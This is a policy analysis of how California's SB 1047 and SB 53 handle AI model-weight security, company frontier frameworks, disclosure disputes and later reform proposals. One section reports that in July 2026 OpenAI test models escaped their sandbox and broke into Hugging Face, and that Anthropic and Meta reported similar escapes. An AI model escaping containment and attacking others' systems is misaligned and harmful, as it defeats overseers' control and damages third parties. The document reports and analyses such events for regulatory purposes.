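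The wider definition helps determine which employees the whistleblower chapter covers, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but it does not make any more thefts reportable. It makes an engineer who guards weights mainly as company property more likely to qualify. The engineer must also have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of SB 53's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Telling the Attorney General that the company ignores its published security plan would meet that test, but disclosing a theft might not if the company had followed its plan and the danger was unclear.

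### One theft under both bills

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an unreleased model, and nobody is hurt. The developer spent $500 million on computing power to train the model, used more than 10^26 operations, and earns billions of dollars a year, so both bills would apply to it. It has not violated either one before.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty breached | Reasonable protection, if the company's security fell short of it | Compliance with its own framework, if the company broke a promise in it |
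| Report due | Within 72 hours, if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | None |
| Maximum fine | $50 million, if the theft met the harm condition | $1 million per violation |
| Court order to improve security | Possible | No express provision |

The theft alone would not prove a breach of either law. Under SB 1047, the company could have argued that no reasonable developer would have stopped such a capable attacker. Under SB 53, it only has to show that it did what its framework described. A company with weak security and modest promises would therefore have faced much more legal risk under SB 1047.

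Under SB 1047, a company's duty to report the theft of a model's weights would have depended on how dangerous the model was. Under SB 53, the company can lawfully keep the theft from the state if no one has been hurt as a result. If someone used the stolen model to injure people a year later, the company would have to report within 15 days of discovering the connection, but it might never discover it.

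SB 1047's $50 million figure, 10% of the training cost, is the least certain entry. That fine would have been available only if a court accepted that a developer's own weights counted as stolen property, or that the theft posed an imminent threat to public safety. Otherwise, SB 1047 would have allowed no fine, whereas SB 53 would still allow one for a broken promise. But SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is only 0.2% of what this company spent on training, and the Attorney General would have to prove 50 separate violations to reach $50 million.

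### The arguments over disclosure in 2025

Anthropic supported SB 53. In a letter reproduced in the committee's September analysis, it praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". It argued that competition could tempt laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that a common legal duty would reduce that temptation. The bill resembled Anthropic's own 2024 proposal but omitted that proposal's liability for catastrophes that a defective plan helped to cause. SB 53 also lets companies declare very weak security practices, which Anthropic had warned in 2024 they might do.

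Neither OpenAI nor Meta appears in the committee's September list of registered supporters and opponents. Their absence does not prove they were neutral, and the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. Both had already made voluntary safety commitments of the kind Wiener wanted to put into law.

The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it unless the legislature amended it, and in July their coalition criticised the weight-security clause. They argued that publishing a detailed account of a company's defences would help attackers, and was almost like a bank posting its camera positions and guard routines online.

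This criticism of the July draft's demand for "specific detail" was fair, even though the draft allowed redactions. It applies much less to the final text, which asks only for a company's approach. Bommasani and colleagues also rejected the idea that secrecy alone would keep AI systems safe, although they advised care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities. For example, a company can reveal that it limits access to weights without naming the employees who have access. But a statement general enough to be safe may tell the public very little.

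In September the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still objected to having to justify redactions. They also called a $1 million fine excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Their stronger complaint was that the bill ignored small developers of dangerous models, which applies to security too because a small company's weights are no harder to steal than a large one's.

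The Secure AI Project and other supporters of disclosure argued that SB 53 imposed little burden because it required companies to explain their methods and did not prescribe technical standards. A fixed security standard could also become outdated as attackers improve. Bommasani and colleagues added that publication could start a "race to the top", in which companies adopt better practices because everyone can see which ones lag behind. But they expected this to happen when outsiders also verified the companies' claims, which SB 53 does not require.

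ARI made the most damaging objection, that a company can abandon a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy". SB 53 requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, along with a justification, but it does not require the justification to be good. It also does not require advance notice, so a company could arguably start following a weaker security plan up to 30 days before the public learns of it. The developer would still be liable for breaking the old plan while that plan applied, but the Attorney General could enforce only the weaker plan for conduct after the change.

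## SB 53's first year: published security plans, incidents and proposed changes

Several AI companies had policies on weight security before SB 53 took effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares 12 companies' policies, lists weight security among their shared components. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can enforce what a large developer's frontier AI framework says about weight security, so the exact wording now matters.

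### What five companies publish about weight security

Anthropic was the first major company to publish a framework, on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic said the framework covers how it protects model weights, but did not describe the measures. It also said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond what the law requires.

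SB 53 requires a company to follow its frontier AI framework, so a stronger promise that appears only in a separate voluntary policy is probably not enforceable in the same way. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a voluntary standard for protecting weights from theft, aimed mainly at non-state attackers. Whether the Attorney General could enforce that standard depends on how much of it Anthropic repeated in its SB 53 framework. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework* meant to meet the baseline legal requirements and a separate Preparedness Framework that can go further.

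Google DeepMind and Meta describe their security in general safety frameworks whose connection to SB 53 is less prominent. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Meta published the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* the same month, with a post titled *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, has published two versions of its framework, xAI (2025) on December 31 and xAI (2026) on June 30.

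| | Outside attackers named | Insiders | Level of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | Screening, training and monitoring | None stated |
| Google DeepMind | Well-resourced non-state actors | Covered | "Security Level 2+" for dangerous misuse capabilities, with exceptions |
| Meta | "External" threats | "Internal" threats | Depends on the model's risk threshold |
| xAI, June 2026 | Non-state and state-sponsored actors | Named as a threat | None stated |

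OpenAI describes its methods in the most detail. It encrypts weights, monitors them continuously and controls access to them, giving multi-party approval and detailed logging as examples. Because these are examples, OpenAI could argue that it never promised multi-party approval for every copy. But its security programme covers model weights in general, which largely avoids the dispute over what SB 53 means by "unreleased".

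Google comes closest to promising a particular level of protection. According to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Security Level 2+ is the second of RAND's five levels plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors. However, Google DeepMind can accept a lower level if it judges the existing security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every company used that test, companies could justify poor security by pointing to each other's. Google also wrote that its precautions would protect society only if all relevant organisations offered similar protection, which is close to an argument for a common standard.

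In its December version, xAI said its security was sufficient to prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor". If a criminal gang had stolen the weights, that would have been strong evidence that the statement was false. The security section of the June version drops this claim. Instead, xAI promises to maintain a "Security Goal", a document identifying the attackers its defences are designed to stop, and to review it every year. The list must include state-sponsored actors, which is a more ambitious aim, but xAI does not promise in that section to publish the document or to succeed against anyone on the list.

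The June version helps outside readers in one way, by naming the federal publication NIST 800-171 as a basis for xAI's security standards. But Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned that a company could replace a commitment by publishing a new policy, and the revision resembles that. Anthropic had predicted that SB 53 would stop companies from abandoning commitments "quietly". Anyone can compare xAI's two versions, but the change could still go unnoticed if nobody does.

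Meta makes part of its security disclosure in the reports it publishes when it releases a model, and each report will include an overview of how Meta protects the weights. The public therefore gets little information about a particular model's security during development, when someone could already steal the weights.

Companies can also redact details. Meta reserves the right to redact its model reports to protect trade secrets or as the law allows, and says it will explain its reasons where it can do so safely. But vague wording may conceal more than redaction does. SB 53 requires a company to describe and justify what it redacts from its framework, but a company that writes only "access controls" has made no redaction to justify.

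It is hard to tell how much of this detail California's law produced. OpenAI's document also serves as a public summary under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI's June version borrows terms from that code. A company that must satisfy both has a reason to write more than SB 53 requires.

### Outside assessments and an alleged violation

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited all five companies with publishing fuller frameworks but said these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. The analysis of Google's framework also criticised its reliance on internal judgement. Both assessed whole frameworks, but their criticisms also apply to weight security.

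OpenAI and xAI cite SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which outside auditors check whether a company's controls worked as described over several months. These evaluations are useful evidence that a company follows its own procedures, but they do not establish that the procedures would stop a foreign intelligence service.

A watchdog accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law, watchdog claims* (2026) reports that the dispute concerned the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The watchdog could not sue under SB 53.

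### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident was not a theft of OpenAI's weights. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes days later, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

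The state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to stolen weights. A break-in at another company can expose confidential data and reveal a serious failure of containment without physically hurting anyone. The state may learn of such an event only if the developer volunteers the information or someone else discovers it.

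The security clause was a poor fit too, since it concerns the unauthorized modification or transfer of weights. A developer could protect its weights perfectly and still let a model attack someone else's computers. Some defences, such as limits on outgoing connections, can make it harder both for a model to reach the internet and for a thief to send large weight files out of a data centre.

OpenAI states in its framework that it runs models in sandboxes, or isolated environments, "with restricted egress by default", meaning that outgoing connections are limited unless someone allows them. The framework reportedly dates from late May, so this statement was probably in force during the July break-in. The Attorney General could argue that OpenAI failed to do what it described, and would not have to show that anyone was injured. OpenAI could answer that a sandbox with an undiscovered flaw is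 still a sandbox and that "by default" allows exceptions. The argument would be difficult for either side, but the duty to follow a framework might cover an event that the reporting rule did not.

Wiener said that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, according to Pho. Wiener had a point about reporting, because SB 1047's test was increased risk, so an incident could still have been reportable even if it injured no one.

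### Security failures that stop short of the weights

SB 53 also leaves out some more familiar kinds of security failure. An attacker might enter a developer's business systems through a supplier's software and take internal documents without reaching the weights. SB 53's rule on weights would not require the developer to report this break-in, even if the same weakness could have let the attacker go further.

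An employee could secretly record meetings about how the company trains its models. A rival might find that knowledge as useful as the weights, but SB 53's security clause does not cover it.

### Proposals for stronger security rules

Anthropic (2026) published the year's most detailed proposal on weight security in June, before the July break-in. It was a policy framework written mainly for the federal government, though states could adapt it. The framework would require large developers to maintain a security programme covering weights, training systems, partners' access and internal development processes. The programme would have to be "robust to external and insider threats" and proportionate to the consequences of a breach.

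Developers would describe this programme to the public in general terms and give a government agency detailed documents on request. They would also have to run regular penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them. These tests would cover secret training methods as well as weights. Keeping the details confidential answers the objection that publishing them helps attackers, while still letting the state see more than a brief summary.

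Anthropic also wanted developers to report within 15 days any unauthorized copying of weights out of their systems, even if it harmed no one. Developers would also have to report deliberate, malicious changes to weights. But the definition does not expressly include an intruder who uses a model without copying or changing it.

This was a considerable change from 2024, when Anthropic wanted each developer to decide what its own safety plan contained. The new proposal, which has no legal force, would require adequate protection, much as SB 1047 would have done. It still sets no technical standard, so an agency or court would have to decide what counts as "robust" against government hackers.

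According to Constantin, OpenAI asked California on August 21 to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in but would not cover an ordinary theft of weights.

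OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout model development to stop models from getting around internal controls. Such protections could help against human thieves, but the request as Constantin describes it does not mention weights. OpenAI was not among SB 53's registered opponents in September 2025, and Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, describe its position as soft support. Constantin therefore overstates the change by presenting the request as a reversal by a company that once fought the law. The request contrasts more clearly with OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 in 2024.

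Newsom responded to the year's events with an executive order in September. He convened experts to recommend changes and directed state agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 813 sets up a system of independent organisations that can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence.

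A registered auditor could check whether a developer follows its published security plan. But the governor's office described mandatory outside oversight as a new recommendation, which suggests that neither law requires every frontier developer to accept such a check.

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a November report by the Government Operations Agency, recommended that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. Under its proposals, independent organisations would verify safety during training, development and deployment. Developers would report more kinds of incident, and the state could order an emergency shutdown. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill with yearly audits and a shutdown requirement.

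None of the headline recommendations in the Governor of California's announcement mentions model weights. A baseline standard could include a minimum level of weight security, and wider incident reporting could cover weight thefts that cause no injury. Whether they would do so depends on the details, and the recommendations are not law.

More cautious proposals came from the Carnegie Endowment the same month. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defended SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. It argued that California must still decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. It also called for the state to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents and to build its capacity for outside assessment.

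Their summary does not single out weight security, but the question of detail matters especially for it. If the state accepted a sentence such as "we control access to weights", SB 53 would reveal very little about how well companies protect them. One member of the writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53's incident reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's 2025 expert group, has moved to Anthropic.

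### The case against state mandates

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledged that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed. The first concern has some force against fixed security standards, but less against a duty to report stolen weights, because the state can learn that a defence has failed without knowing which defences work best.

Shen and Lim report that OpenAI and Meta warned that a patchwork of state laws could hamper American innovation, and that industry lobby groups remained opposed. Meeting several conflicting security standards in the same data centre could be expensive. Disclosure rules cause less difficulty, as OpenAI showed by writing one document for both California and the European Union.

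New York and Illinois have so far added frameworks similar to SB 53, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills with international rules and finds that they repeatedly require developers to write a framework that includes security measures and publish it, often with redactions. New York's 2025 bill went further than SB 53 on reporting because it could have required developers to report a theft of weights before anyone was hurt.

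According to CSIS, the federal government's stated goal is a national framework that overrides the patchwork of state laws and reduces the burden on companies. Newsom said that President Trump "leaves AI regulation up to the companies themselves". Some companies would accept national rules but want to keep state laws until strong federal ones exist. Anthropic argued that Congress should override state law only with a rigorous system at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposed.

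Newsom's description may also be too simple. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) described a federal framework that reportedly includes a 30-day review of models before release. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and even the developer's employees might have limited access. For those 30 days, these measures would be a more concrete protection against theft than anything SB 53 requires. But a model's weights can be worth stealing for months before and after the review. Because Washington has kept the rules private, outsiders also cannot judge how well they would work.
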